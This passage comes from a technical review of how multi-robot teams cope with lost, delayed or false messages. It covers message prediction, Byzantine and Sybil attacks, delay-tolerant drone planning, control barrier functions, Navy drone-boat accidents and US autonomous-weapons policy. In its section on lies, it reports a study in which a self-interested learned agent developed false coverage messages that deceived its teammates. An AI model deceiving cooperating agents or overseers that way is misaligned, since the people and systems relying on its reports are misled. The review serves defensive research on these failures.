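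The guarantee depends on an accurate model and on teammates that keep following the plan, so it does not cover a robot that has broken down. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of robots. Two robots on the small test grid required 15,625 variables, and a third would bring that to almost 2 million.

The plan with the lowest total correlation can also be the wrong choice, because total correlation sums the robots' dependence on each other over the whole mission, regardless of when they need to communicate. *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions* (2025) gives an example in which the plan with the lowest total correlation, 0.591, requires three agents to coordinate when a limit on communication prevents it. A plan with a total correlation of 0.693 stays within the limit and always succeeds. If engineers know where the radio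 will fail, they should plan for those places directly.

### Hidden loss of contact

Imputation creates a safety problem that none of these scores measure. Kafadar and colleagues write that an agent using predicted observations can continue "without explicit awareness of the underlying communication failure". The method is meant to let agents do this through a gap of a few steps, but doing so during a long outage can be dangerous.

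Suppose two robots search a mine, and one falls just after losing contact. The other robot's predictor keeps moving its estimate of the fallen robot's position forward at 0.5 metres per second, so after a minute the estimate is 30 metres further down the tunnel. The working robot avoids that tunnel because its teammate seems to be searching it, and nobody searches it for survivors. If the software had repeated the last message instead, the teammate would at least have appeared to stand still. Imaginary teammates that follow a shared plan cause the same error.

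Herald's confidence score reduces this risk but does not remove it. StarCraft units die, so Herald's training data includes teammates that suddenly stop acting, but a network can still assign high confidence to a wrong prediction when it meets a kind of failure that was missing from its training. Hu and colleagues report how the score affects the win rate, but not how often predictions with a given confidence are correct. A low score only makes the robot rely more on its own information and any messages it actually receives, and never makes it stop or turn back.

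Herald already has the count that a lost-contact mode needs, since $g$ rises by one for every step without a message. The published design uses this count only to predict and check messages. Engineers could also use it to trigger a fail-safe behaviour and to show the operator which teammate positions are predictions. The fail-safe timer must reset only when a message actually arrives. If it also reset when the policy received a predicted message, it would never go off.

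A learned policy can also receive a flag for each missing message. In Santos and colleagues' tests of dropout training, these flags improved scores in some games and lowered them slightly in others. The flags let a policy behave differently when contact ends, but whether it does so safely depends on its training, and a handwritten rule is easier to check.

One reasonable design would use predictions for the first few seconds, then switch to a second policy trained without messages. The pursuit results support this, since the team trained without messages did best when every link was broken. But the other robots would still be predicting the silent robot's actions from its original policy, so their predictions would become less accurate as soon as it switched. Engineers would therefore have to include the switch in the predictors' training, which is easier if the switching rule is simple and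 the same for every robot.

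## False messages from faulty or captured teammates

Herald's predictions deal with messages that fail to arrive. A robot with a dirty camera, or a drone that an opponent has captured, instead sends messages that arrive but are false. Because teammates often cannot tell an accidental fault from a deliberate lie, *Swarm Oracle* (2025) treats both as Byzantine faults, the general term for faults in which a member of a system may behave in any way. Captured robots can do more damage than broken ones because they can coordinate their lies.

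### A rescue team with adversarial members

*AdverSAR* (2022) tries to prepare a learned rescue team to coordinate when some of its robots are adversarial and messages between robots may be misleading. In simulation, the team searches an area full of obstacles for targets at unknown locations and tries to keep the average time to find a target short. Each robot can interact with only some of its neighbours at any time, so it cannot consult the whole team before deciding where to go.

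The system uses centralised training with decentralised execution, and the team trains in scenarios that mix cooperation with competition. Training is hierarchical and uses meta-learning, which generally means practising on varied tasks so that a policy adapts faster to a new one. The aim is a team that can change how it coordinates, which should help when a teammate proves unreliable.

*AdverSAR* reports that its approach is effective in several grid worlds with different honest and adversarial robots, target locations and rewards. Grid worlds greatly simplify movement and sensing, so this is only early evidence about a real rescue. An average search time can also hide the worst result of a false message. If a robot falsely reports that a room is empty, the team may find most survivors quickly but reach the one in that room far too late.

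*AdverSAR* is therefore best seen as a starting point. Later work also trains teams against an adversary. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025), for example, uses an adversary that blocks the team's key channels, but this removes messages rather than falsifying them.

### When a lie is worse than silence

A robot that receives no message can still act on its own observations, but a false message can override them because the policy learned to rely on messages in training, when they were always true. Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors and would pick the right one half the time by itself. A true message could raise that to 100%, while a false one that the robot follows lowers it to zero.

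Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) measured the effect in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a cooperative team, froze its policies and replaced one member with an agent rewarded only for its own results. They did not instruct this agent to lie. In two of the three tasks, agents earned reward for covering cells that no agent had covered yet, in the whole area or in one half of it. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their assigned goals without occupying the same cell. The table shows the average reward of the cooperative agents.

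| Task | Honest team with messages | Honest team without messages | Selfish agent present but silent | Selfish agent sending messages | After the team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the area | 67.1 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Cover one half | 52.9 | 38.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reach goals | 29.1 | 22.4 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

In all three tasks the team did worse with the selfish agent's messages than with no messages at all, although in the second task the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. The selfish agent's reward was 112% to 229% higher when it could send messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to decode the messages and found that the selfish agent was reporting false coverage, which misled its teammates about what remained to be done.

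The agents lied only when they competed for something. When walls kept the selfish agent away from the others' cells, its messages made no difference. Members of a rescue team that share one reward have no competing interests to teach them to lie, so the result is mainly a warning about captured robots, whose new operator has a conflicting goal. The team recovered most of its losses by training further alongside the selfish agent, but a rescue team cannot retrain halfway through a mission, and might need to retrain for each new lying agent.

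### Acting on many small subsets of messages

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that comes with a proof. During training, each agent acts on its own observations and a random subset of $k$ messages. In use, it runs the same policy on every possible subset of that size. It then takes the most common action if the actions are separate options, such as north or south, or the median if they are numbers, such as a speed.

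If a robot receives eight messages and two are false, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only true messages. For subsets of three, only 20 of the 56 do. Larger subsets give the policy more information at once but are more likely to include a false message.

For numerical actions, a team of $N$ agents with at most $C$ false messages per receiver needs

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

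which means that more than half of the subsets must be clean. Pairs pass, with 15 against a threshold of 14, and triples fail, with 20 against 28. When the condition holds, the median lies between the lowest and highest answers from clean subsets. With pairs, even if all 13 contaminated answers are absurdly high, the middle of the list still falls among the 15 clean ones.

When a robot chooses among separate options, the guarantee holds only if the winning action gets more votes than there are contaminated subsets. With pairs, that means at least 14 of the 28 votes. Even though most pairs are clean, the 13 contaminated pairs could all vote for east and win if the clean pairs split eight to seven between north and south. The uncorrupted messages must therefore also lead to nearly the same decision. A robot can check whether the guarantee applies at each step by counting the votes, provided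 that its designers were right about the maximum number of false messages.

The method assumes that fewer than half of the messages are false and that the robot's own observations are sound. With eight messages, up to three can be false, but if three are, only 10 of the 28 possible pairs contain no false message, so the robot has to consider messages one at a time.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure safety, because it only keeps the action close to what honest messages would have produced, which may still be a bad action. For numerical actions, the median can even be worse than every honest answer. If some clean subsets suggest steering left around a pillar and others suggest steering right, the median may point straight at the pillar. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the range between good actions can contain unsafe ones.

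In their main test, nine agents looked for food of their own colour while the attacker tried to mislead one of them. Using pairs of messages, the victim did about as well with one or two false senders as with none. With three, more than the guarantee covers, it still did better than undefended agents, which sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored messages. The agents had learned how to act but communicated by fixed protocols. A smaller test on image classification used learned messages and had similar results.

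Sun's group also tried training agents against a learned attacker, an approach related to *AdverSAR*'s. These agents were no more robust than ordinary ones, because they could not adapt to arbitrary changes in several messages. The experiment did not include *AdverSAR*, but it gives reason to doubt that training against adversaries is enough. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) adds to that doubt, since attacks with carefully chosen targets and timing had more impact even on the more robust communication methods it tested. The subset guarantee depends only on how many messages an attack affects, however sophisticated the attack is.

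### Herald's check on incoming messages

The subset method needs a policy trained for it, but Herald, the module that fills in missing messages, has an optional verifier that works with a team that has already been trained. Before accepting a message, the verifier predicts its content from earlier accepted messages and the receiver's own information. It then measures how far the message differs from the prediction and how uncertain the prediction was, since a large difference means little when the prediction is uncertain. A trained classifier turns these measurements into a trust score.

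The verifier then adjusts the score using the other messages that arrived in the same step. Messages with low trust scores count for less, and a cap limits the influence of any one message. If the final score is below a threshold, Herald discards the message and fills the gap with a prediction, as if the radio had lost it. This also keeps the false message out of Herald's memory.

Hu and colleagues tested three kinds of manipulation. One changed some of a message's 33 fields to other valid values, another resent a genuine message from 10 to 30 steps earlier, and the third changed the fields most likely to alter the receiver's action. The third did the most damage, but it requires the attacker to know the receiver's internal state, so it is an idealised worst case. Resending old messages did the least damage because their contents had once been true.

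When the manipulation changed only 10 of the 33 fields, the team without a verifier sometimes won more battles than with no attack. The radio was losing 90% of genuine messages, while the manipulated ones always arrived and were mostly accurate. A false message is therefore worse than a missing one only if its errors matter more to the decision than its accurate content. For example, a survivor report with the wrong battery level is still useful, but it may not be if it gives the wrong tunnel.

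With the verifiers on, the team's win rate returned to roughly its level without attacks, even when false messages were more frequent than in training or the attacker controlled whole robots instead of single links. At the highest rate used in training, a link delivered a genuine message 10% of the time and a false one 50% of the time, so five out of six arriving messages were false. The subset method cannot give a guarantee at that rate because it needs an honest majority. Herald does not need one because it also uses a learned prediction of what teammates normally do.

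However, Hu's group trained a separate verifier for each kind of manipulation and used the matching one in each test. A real robot would not have advance information about which kind it would face, and the group did not report testing a verifier on a kind it was not trained for. All the tests used one StarCraft scenario. The win rates do not measure how often the verifiers rejected honest messages. In a rescue, the most valuable report may be a surprising one, such as news that a passage has just collapsed, and a verifier that relies too heavily on its predictions would discard it.

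Filling the gap with a prediction is also a problem when the sender is a captured robot, because the predictor learned from robots that follow the team's policy. It predicts what the captured robot would be doing if nobody had captured it.

### What a signature proves

Digital signatures solve part of the problem. Each robot signs its messages with a secret key, so receivers can check that a message came from a holder of that key and wasn't altered on the way. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading the messages. Together, signatures and encryption stop an opponent with only a radio from inventing teammates or changing reports in transit. A resent old message still has a valid signature, so the signed part must also include a time or sequence number.

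Signing messages uses bandwidth. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, or 512 bits, which triples the size of a packet containing one of HetNet's 32-bit codes and a 224-bit header. A shorter check based on one key shared by the whole team would avoid most of this increase, but an opponent who captured one robot could then send messages in any teammate's name.

A signature cannot show that a message is true. A robot with a dirty camera signs its wrong reports correctly, and so does a captured robot whose key still works. Sun and colleagues point out that encryption does not help either if the attacker changes a message before the robot sends it. Operators can revoke a captured robot's key, but only after they learn of the capture, and the revocation has to reach every teammate over the same unreliable radio.

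### Checking claims against the world

A robot's own sensors are its one source of evidence that a lying teammate does not control. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight simulated drones whose coordination rules were handwritten. One compromised drone invented up to eight fake teammates, which claimed areas and reported walls that did not exist. Without a defence, the most damaging of these attacks left 25% of the space unexplored on average, and 45% in offices. The team finished early, but no drone crashed and no message was lost, so in a rescue the crew outside would have no sign that part of the building had not been searched.

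Signed messages would have kept out the fake teammates, but they need keys and a trusted authority set up before the mission. Mahesh's group instead had each drone record who had reported each part of its map and compare those reports with what it later saw. This alone brought exploration back to more than 99%. In a stricter version, each drone ignored a newcomer until it had physically seen the newcomer, or until two other drones it had physically seen had vouched for the newcomer. When there was no attack, the stricter version increased the time to explore 90% of a map from 134 to 155 seconds.

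The experiment did not include a drone that sends false messages under its own name, as a captured drone with a valid key would. Comparing messages with the receiving drone's own observations should work there too, but only in places that another drone visits. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, studied such an insider in a simulated survey team with authenticated messages. Repeating a teammate's measurement limits how much false data the insider can get into the map, but each repeat uses budget that could have gone towards surveying new ground. Large language models controlled the honest robots, and how much they re-checked was unpredictable, so this protection is hard to rely on.

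A radio signal can also provide evidence about whether to trust its sender. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) uses such evidence, which is uncertain and only needs to be right on average. The method doesn't need extra links between honest robots, but the team may take longer to agree while it builds confidence.

Once a team suspects a member, it has to decide what to do about it. In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) built a detector for faulty agents in simulated traffic-signal networks that use learned communication. In one test with 25 agents, it gave a faulty agent a higher suspicion score than an honest one in about 84% of comparisons. That is accurate enough to direct an engineer's attention but not to expel agents automatically, and Murimi separates detecting a fault from limiting its effects. In *Self-governed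 access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), robots vote to remove suspected members, and they sometimes remove honest ones. *Swarm Oracle* lets faulty robots keep participating and regain their reputation. This makes sense when the fault is a dirty camera that somebody can clean, but it also lets a captured robot send more false messages.

### Too few witnesses

Most of these defences compare a suspicious message with honest ones, and heavy packet loss can leave too few honest ones for the comparison. Suppose the robot in the earlier example has eight teammates, two of which send false messages, and each message has an independent 90% chance of being lost. The robot receives nothing on 43% of steps. Honest messages outnumber false ones on 40%, and false messages equal or outnumber honest ones on the remaining 17%. So when the robot receives any messages, it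 lacks an honest majority about 30% of the time, even though three quarters of its teammates are honest.

If the false messages always get through, as Hu's group assumed, the robot has an honest majority on fewer than 2% of steps. An opponent could cause this by jamming the honest robots' signals and transmitting false messages at high power.

Waiting helps if the fact being checked does not change. Under the same 90% loss, a robot hears from at least two of its six honest teammates on only 11% of steps, but the chance of hearing from at least two over ten steps is about 98%. At ten decisions a second, a two-witness rule therefore delays a decision by about a second. That delay is acceptable when deciding whether a room has been searched, but not when steering around a moving robot. The benefit of waiting also depends on losses being independent. A robot behind a rock wall may be in contact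 with only one teammate for ten minutes, and if that teammate is faulty, waiting does not provide a second witness.

Even with a perfect radio, there may be no teammate who can check a robot's report. The subset method works because accurate messages usually overlap, so different subsets lead to similar decisions. But a good search team tries to avoid overlap by sending each robot somewhere different, so often only one robot has seen a given room and no other can confirm or contradict its report. Sending a second robot to every room would solve this but could take nearly twice as long.

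A less demanding rule would depend on how much harm a false report could do. If a single robot reports a survivor, the team could immediately send another robot or a rescuer to check, because a false report would waste only one trip. A false report that a room is empty could lead to a death, so the team could mark a room as unconfirmed when only one robot has reported it empty, and return to it when a robot is free.

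## Avoiding collisions when information is out of date

A message that was accurate when it was sent can also mislead a robot, because the sender may have stopped or turned since then. If the two robots' paths cross, they can collide.

### Drone boats off California

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, Jeans reported for Reuters that August. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. The Maritime Executive (2025) describes a video in which the moving boat approaches at high speed and seems to keep going after the collision.

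Boats had also stopped in an earlier trial in May, when the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that ran Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs, idled automatically and became a hazard to other vessels, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), which Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* excerpts. Crews were still towing them ashore at 9 the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected the software configuration immediately.

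Katrina Manson describes a June accident with a BlackSea drone boat in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). A towboat was pulling the drone out to sea with its autonomy mode off when an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the lock on that mode. The drone's autonomy software, from the defence company L3Harris, required it to stay 80 metres away from all other objects. The drone sped off while still tied to the towboat, swerved and capsized the towboat, throwing its captain into the water. Another captain steered between the drone and the person in the water, and a third boat completed the rescue. The drone boats now have a physical button to block such accidental commands, and they display their current mode prominently.

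A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both software failures and human error caused the June and July accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Such breakdowns are plausible when different companies build the boat and write the software that steers it. But this account comes from one anonymous source, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. None of the reports mentions a learned policy, and an engineer could write the 80-metre rule in one line. The reports also do not establish whether the moving boat in July had an old position for the stalled boat, no position, or a correct position that its software failed to use.

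Lattice has worked better since then. Sandboxx reports that boats of the same BlackSea type used it to strike a retired warship at the RIMPAC naval exercise in 2026, but hitting a large target is a different task from avoiding another boat.

Stopping is a common fail-safe behaviour, and a boat alone in open water can usually idle safely. But in a group, a stopped boat is an obstacle that the others may not be prepared to avoid. Suppose two boats travel in line at 15 metres per second, 100 metres apart, and the leader stops suddenly without sending a message. The follower reaches it in less than 7 seconds. If the follower's software calculates the leader's position from its last reported speed, it will still estimate a gap of 100 metres when the boats collide.

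### How much distance old information takes up

Two drones that fly straight at each other, each at speed $v$, need a distance of at least

$$d = 2v\tau+\frac{v^2}{a}+s$$

when they start to brake. Here $\tau$ is the age of the last message, $a$ is how hard each drone can brake and $s$ is the separation they must keep. Suppose each flies at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the message is 0.5 seconds old, and they must stay 2 metres apart. They have come 10 metres closer since the message, they need 10 metres each to stop, and the separation adds 2, so

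$$10+20+2=32\ \text{metres}$$

With a message 3 seconds old they need 82 metres, and with one 10 seconds old they need 222. Slowing down greatly reduces the distance needed because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 5 metres per second and the original half-second delay, 12 metres are enough.

The formula assumes that both drones brake. If only one does, it stops after 2 seconds and the other keeps coming. They will then collide from any starting distance unless one of them moves aside, which the stalled boat could not do.

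### Holding back a new path

To avoid collisions, many drone planners have each drone share its whole path, including where it will be at each moment, and plan around the paths it receives. This fails if two drones choose conflicting paths at nearly the same time and start flying them before either receives the other's message.

Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MADER*, prevent this by making each drone wait before it switches to a new path. Engineers wrote the planner, and no part of its coordination is learned. A drone follows its current path while it goes through these steps:

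1. It calculates a new path that avoids all the paths it has stored for its teammates.
2. It checks the new path against messages that arrived during the calculation, and starts again if there is a conflict.
3. It broadcasts the new path as a candidate.
4. For a fixed time, the delay check, it keeps comparing the candidate with every path that arrives. If it finds a conflict, it discards the candidate and stays on the old path.
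5. If it finds none, it commits to the new path and broadcasts that decision.

Teammates have to avoid both the old path and the candidate until they receive the decision.

The method guarantees collision-free paths if

$$\delta_{\max}\le\delta_{\text{DC}}$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the longest possible message delay and $\delta_{\text{DC}}$ is the length of the delay check. Suppose two drones broadcast conflicting candidates, one slightly before the other. The earlier message takes at most $\delta_{\max}$ to arrive, and the later drone waits at least that long after sending its own. It therefore receives the earlier candidate before it can commit, and discards its own.

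Kondo's group simulated ten drones arranged in a circle flying to the opposite side, with 100 runs for each of five delays. The table shows the percentage of runs without a collision. MADER is the group's earlier planner, which has no delay check.

| Added delay (ms) | Delay check (ms) | Robust MADER | MADER | EDG-Team | EGO-Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 34 |
| 50 | 125 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 27 |
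| 100 | 175 | 100 | 87 | 99 | 27 |
| 200 | 275 | 100 | 72 | 99 | 48 |
| 300 | 375 | 100 | 70 | 99 | 29 |

EDG-Team did almost as well, but in crowded places it switches to a central planner that works out the drones' paths jointly, which requires closer contact.

The wait makes trips longer. In another 100 simulations, with ten moving obstacles and a 50-millisecond delay, the average trip took 15.81 seconds with Robust MADER, 51% longer than the 10.47 seconds with MADER. The distances were almost equal, so the extra time came from flying more slowly and stopping more often. MADER had a collision in one run of that test and Robust MADER had none, which is a small gain for so much extra time. The gain is much larger at the longer delays in the table. Robust MADER also had a deadlock, in which drones block each other and stop making progress, in 1% of runs at the two shortest delays.

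### Flights that broke the delay bound

The group also made 22 flights with up to six real drones, at speeds of up to 5.8 metres per second. In one-minute flights where the drones communicated through a Wi-Fi router, they stood still for 7.4 to 12.3 seconds with Robust MADER and 1.3 to 4.3 seconds with MADER. The experimenters counted seven potential collisions in the five MADER flights and none with Robust MADER.

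The drones used a delay check of 50 milliseconds. In the test pictured in the paper, the mesh network's delay averaged 49.8 milliseconds but reached 483. It exceeded this limit about 25% of the time, and the proof did not apply then. No drones collided, because a late message does harm only if the two paths also conflict. The flights are evidence that the method tolerates some late messages, but they lasted only a few minutes and took place in a laboratory. Two drones flying towards each other at top speed come 5.6 metres closer in 483 milliseconds, and the larger of the two flight areas was 18.4 by 7.5 metres.

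A delay check of 483 milliseconds would have covered every delay in that test, but it would have made each change of path nearly half a second slower. A longer check cannot help when a message never arrives, and Kondo and colleagues state that their planner does not handle complete losses. They describe another planner, AsyncBVC, that tolerates both delays and losses even when no bound on them is known, though its restrictions on future paths can make it more cautious than necessary.

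In three flights, a hardware fault stopped one of the six drones from sending its path to the others, but it still received theirs. It used their paths to avoid them, and there were no collisions. Two drones with the same fault would have been in more danger, since neither would have had the other's path.

### Control barrier functions

Robust MADER checks whole paths. A control barrier function instead restricts what a robot may do at each moment, so it can serve as a safety filter for any policy, including a learned one. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, give the standard definition. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive only in safe states. The robot may then take only actions for which

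$$\dot h(x)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. For $h$ to be a valid barrier function, at least one available action must satisfy this condition in every state.

As a simple example, let $h$ be the distance to a wall in metres and let $\alpha(h)=0.5h$. A robot 10 metres away may approach at up to 5 metres per second, and a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At the wall $h$ is zero, so the robot may not get any closer. If $h$ starts at zero or above and the robot always obeys the condition, $h$ never becomes negative.

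A robot can obey a speed limit only if it can brake hard enough, so $h$ often has to include braking. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, use a function that for two approaching robots is

$$h=\sqrt{2A(d-D)}-c$$

where $d$ is their distance, $D$ the required separation, $c$ the speed at which they approach each other and $A$ their combined braking. For the two drones above, $A$ is 10, $D$ is 2 and $c$ is 20, so $h$ reaches zero at 22 metres. This is the 32 metres of the earlier example without the 10 that the old message added.

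The filter can fail when the distance it receives is wrong. If the drones are 20 metres apart, $h$ is about −1, and braking can no longer keep them at least 2 metres apart. A position report from half a second ago would put them 30 metres apart, where $h$ is 3.7, so the filter may let them fly on.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes how engineers combine such a filter with a learned policy. The policy proposes an action, and an optimiser looks for the closest action that satisfies the condition:

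$$\min_u \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h\ge-\alpha(h)$$

If the proposed action is permitted, the filter leaves it unchanged. The guarantee comes from the condition, so engineers do not have to understand the policy's network, but they need a valid $h$, correct measurements and an accurate model of how the robot moves.

### Learned barriers for large teams

Finding a valid $h$ by hand is difficult for robots with complicated dynamics and limited motors. Zhang's group therefore trained a graph neural network to calculate it from the states of a robot and its neighbours. In most of their simulations, the training program labelled a state safe if the current controller could continue for 32 steps without a collision, and unsafe if there was already a collision. It then adjusted the network to give safe states positive values and unsafe ones negative values, and to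 satisfy the condition on $\dot h$.

A second network learned to copy the actions that a filter with information about the whole team would choose. Once deployed, each robot runs only this network, using local information, so no optimiser checks its actions.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a single valid function of this kind keeps a team of any size safe. The proof does not show that their trained network is such a function, which they write is difficult, if not impossible, to verify. They trained with 8 agents and reported a safety rate above 80% with more than 1,000. The safety rate is the share of agents that never collide, so a rate of 80% would mean that about 205 of 1,024 agents collided. When the agents had much more space, over 98% of 1,024 reached their goals without a collision, even with 128 obstacles.

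In one comparison, a hand-written barrier function was safer than the learned controller. Whenever its filter found no permitted action, the agent braked as hard as it could. Nearly all the agents avoided collisions, but many never reached their goals. More agents reached their goals with the learned controller.

In flight tests, six small drones repeatedly swapped places in 32 trials without a collision, and the researchers also flew teams of eight. A laptop calculated the commands from position data it received by radio, so the flights did not test how drones handle old messages from each other. In the simulations, agents did not need to send each other their planned actions because they all followed the same policy, an assumption that would fail if a teammate stalled.

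Later work has extended the method to more kinds of policy and robot. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) combines learned graph barriers with a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Wu and colleagues list two 2026 methods for mixed teams. One, by Yang's group, labels each robot's type, and the other, by Kim's group, describes how each robot can move, so the method can also cover unfamiliar models. Methods that cover more kinds of robot do not necessarily handle a wider range of radio conditions. *FORMULA* (2026), which also learns barrier functions, assumes that neighbours exchange their states instantly over a network that never changes.

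### A safety distance that grows with silence

Book and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions*, put the age of messages into the barrier itself. Each drone assumes that a silent teammate has kept its last reported velocity, then draws a sphere around the predicted position with radius

$$r=\tfrac12 u_{\max}\tau^2$$

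where $u_{\max}$ is the teammate's greatest possible acceleration. The teammate must be somewhere inside the sphere, however it has steered. The filter keeps the drone outside the sphere plus a fixed margin, which was 0.5 metres in the tests. With the tests' limit of 1.5 metres per second squared, the radius is 0.75 metres after 1 second, 3 after 2 seconds and almost 19 after 5.

A drone sends its position when it calculates that a neighbour needs it, based on the risk of collision and the size of the sphere that the neighbour is probably using. For two drones 10 metres apart, the growing sphere triggers a message within about 3 seconds, and no drone waits more than 5 seconds to send one. In 300 simulated chases with 8 to 16 pursuers, there were no collisions, and the drones sent 64% fewer messages than with one update per second. Runs without communication had 190 collisions in total, but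 the experimenters had also switched off the filter, so the figure does not measure the effect of messages alone.

The proof requires a limit on message age and a permitted action at every step, and a long outage violates both requirements. The sphere's edge moves outwards at $u_{\max}\tau$, which after 1.3 seconds is faster than the drones' top speed of 2 metres per second. A drone that stays near a silent teammate will therefore eventually be inside the sphere, even if the teammate is hovering safely elsewhere.

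The simulated network also delivered every message. Each drone measures how old a neighbour's information about it is by counting from its own last transmission. If that message were lost, the drone would wrongly treat the neighbour's information as current. Requiring an acknowledgement would correct this. A predicted message must not reset the age either, just as it must not reset a fail-safe timer.

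When an outage lasts minutes, teammates need another way to stay apart. They can fly at different heights or stay in separate areas that they agreed on before losing contact, or they can detect each other with their own sensors.

### When the sensors miss a teammate

Onboard sensors remove the radio delay but can fail in ways these experiments did not test. Laboratory tracking systems supplied the positions for Kondo's and Zhang's flights, and Zhang's group simulated the laser scans that its drones used to detect obstacles. Book and Bradley's simulated drones had perfect information about their own positions.

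A missed neighbour is particularly dangerous in a graph-based barrier, because the undetected robot is missing from the graph and the network calculates the same value as it would for empty space. The software therefore needs a separate signal that a sensor is obstructed, for example by smoke, so that it can slow the robot down. If smoke cuts the sensors' range to 15 metres, the two drones in the braking example can still stop in time at up to 8 metres per second each, provided they react immediately.

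The margin must also cover position errors. When drones navigate without satellites, these errors can grow so large that the drones have to measure the distance to each other directly.

### When no action is permitted

Even with perfect information, a filter can run out of permitted actions. Suppose three drones are in a tunnel too narrow for them to pass each other. The outer two are 23 metres apart and fly towards each other at 10 metres per second, while the third hovers halfway between them. Each pair has enough room on its own. The outer two need 22 metres between them, and each needs only 7 metres from the middle drone if the middle drone can back away. But it cannot back away from both. Even if the outer two brake fully, they stop 3 metres apart, and the middle drone needs 4 metres, 2 on each side.

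Wu's group proved that this is a general problem. With three or more robots, a collision can be unavoidable even when every pair satisfies its barrier condition. In their simulated warehouse, where people ignored the robots, the filter had the right constraints for each robot but still failed to keep the required distances in 20% to 70% of episodes, depending on the scenario. Each failure followed a conflict between constraints that the robot could have satisfied individually. The median deepest intrusion was 10% to 17% of the required distance, so most of these failures were near misses. A filter written only for the original types of robot failed in 89% to 100% of episodes with new types.

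Training can reduce the number of conflicts. Wu and colleagues trained a policy with the filter running and penalised it whenever the filter had no solution, which made such cases 18% to 41% less frequent. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) concerns barrier functions for learned vehicle teams. These functions are meant to leave a permitted action at the next step as well as the current one. This stronger requirement is more useful for a robot that cannot stop instantly.

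Engineers still have to choose what the robot does when no action is permitted. Wu's filter picks an action that breaks the constraints as little as possible. The hand-written filter that Zhang's group tested brakes fully, which is simple and worked well when all the agents had current information. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop, because it has to keep moving to stay in the air. For a boat or a ground robot, full braking can recreate the situation in the July test by leaving a stationary vehicle in the path of others that act as if it were still moving.

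A robot that has to stop should announce it repeatedly, if possible over a second channel as well, such as a flashing light that a nearby camera can detect. The announcement may not get through, so teammates also need a rule for when a robot's messages stop arriving. They can treat both its last reported position and the route ahead of it as occupied until a sensor shows otherwise. In a narrow tunnel this may block the only way through, but a robot that waits is more likely to be useful later than one that has collided.

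## What the rules require when the link is lost

A drone team that loses contact with its operator has to follow the rule its owners set beforehand, and the law limits what that rule can be for weapons and aircraft. The main American rule for weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers systems that can select or attack targets with some independence.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The latest public version appears to be the one from January 2023. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that a Pentagon memo on AI had apparently removed the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That requirement is still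 in the 2023 text, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it as current policy ten days after the warning.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as one formation of tanks. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once somebody has activated it.

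The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such rule. It mentions degraded communications and jamming only as possible causes in its definition of "failure".

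Garamone (2023) wrote in the Pentagon's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the revision left the core of the directive unchanged, and Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Both can be right even though the revision removed the lost-communications rule, because the definitions preserve part of its effect. A weapon designed to pick its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The old rule banned such designs, but reviewers can now approve them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

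In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act. The bill would bring back the old rule and extend it to autonomous weapons. The table compares the three texts.

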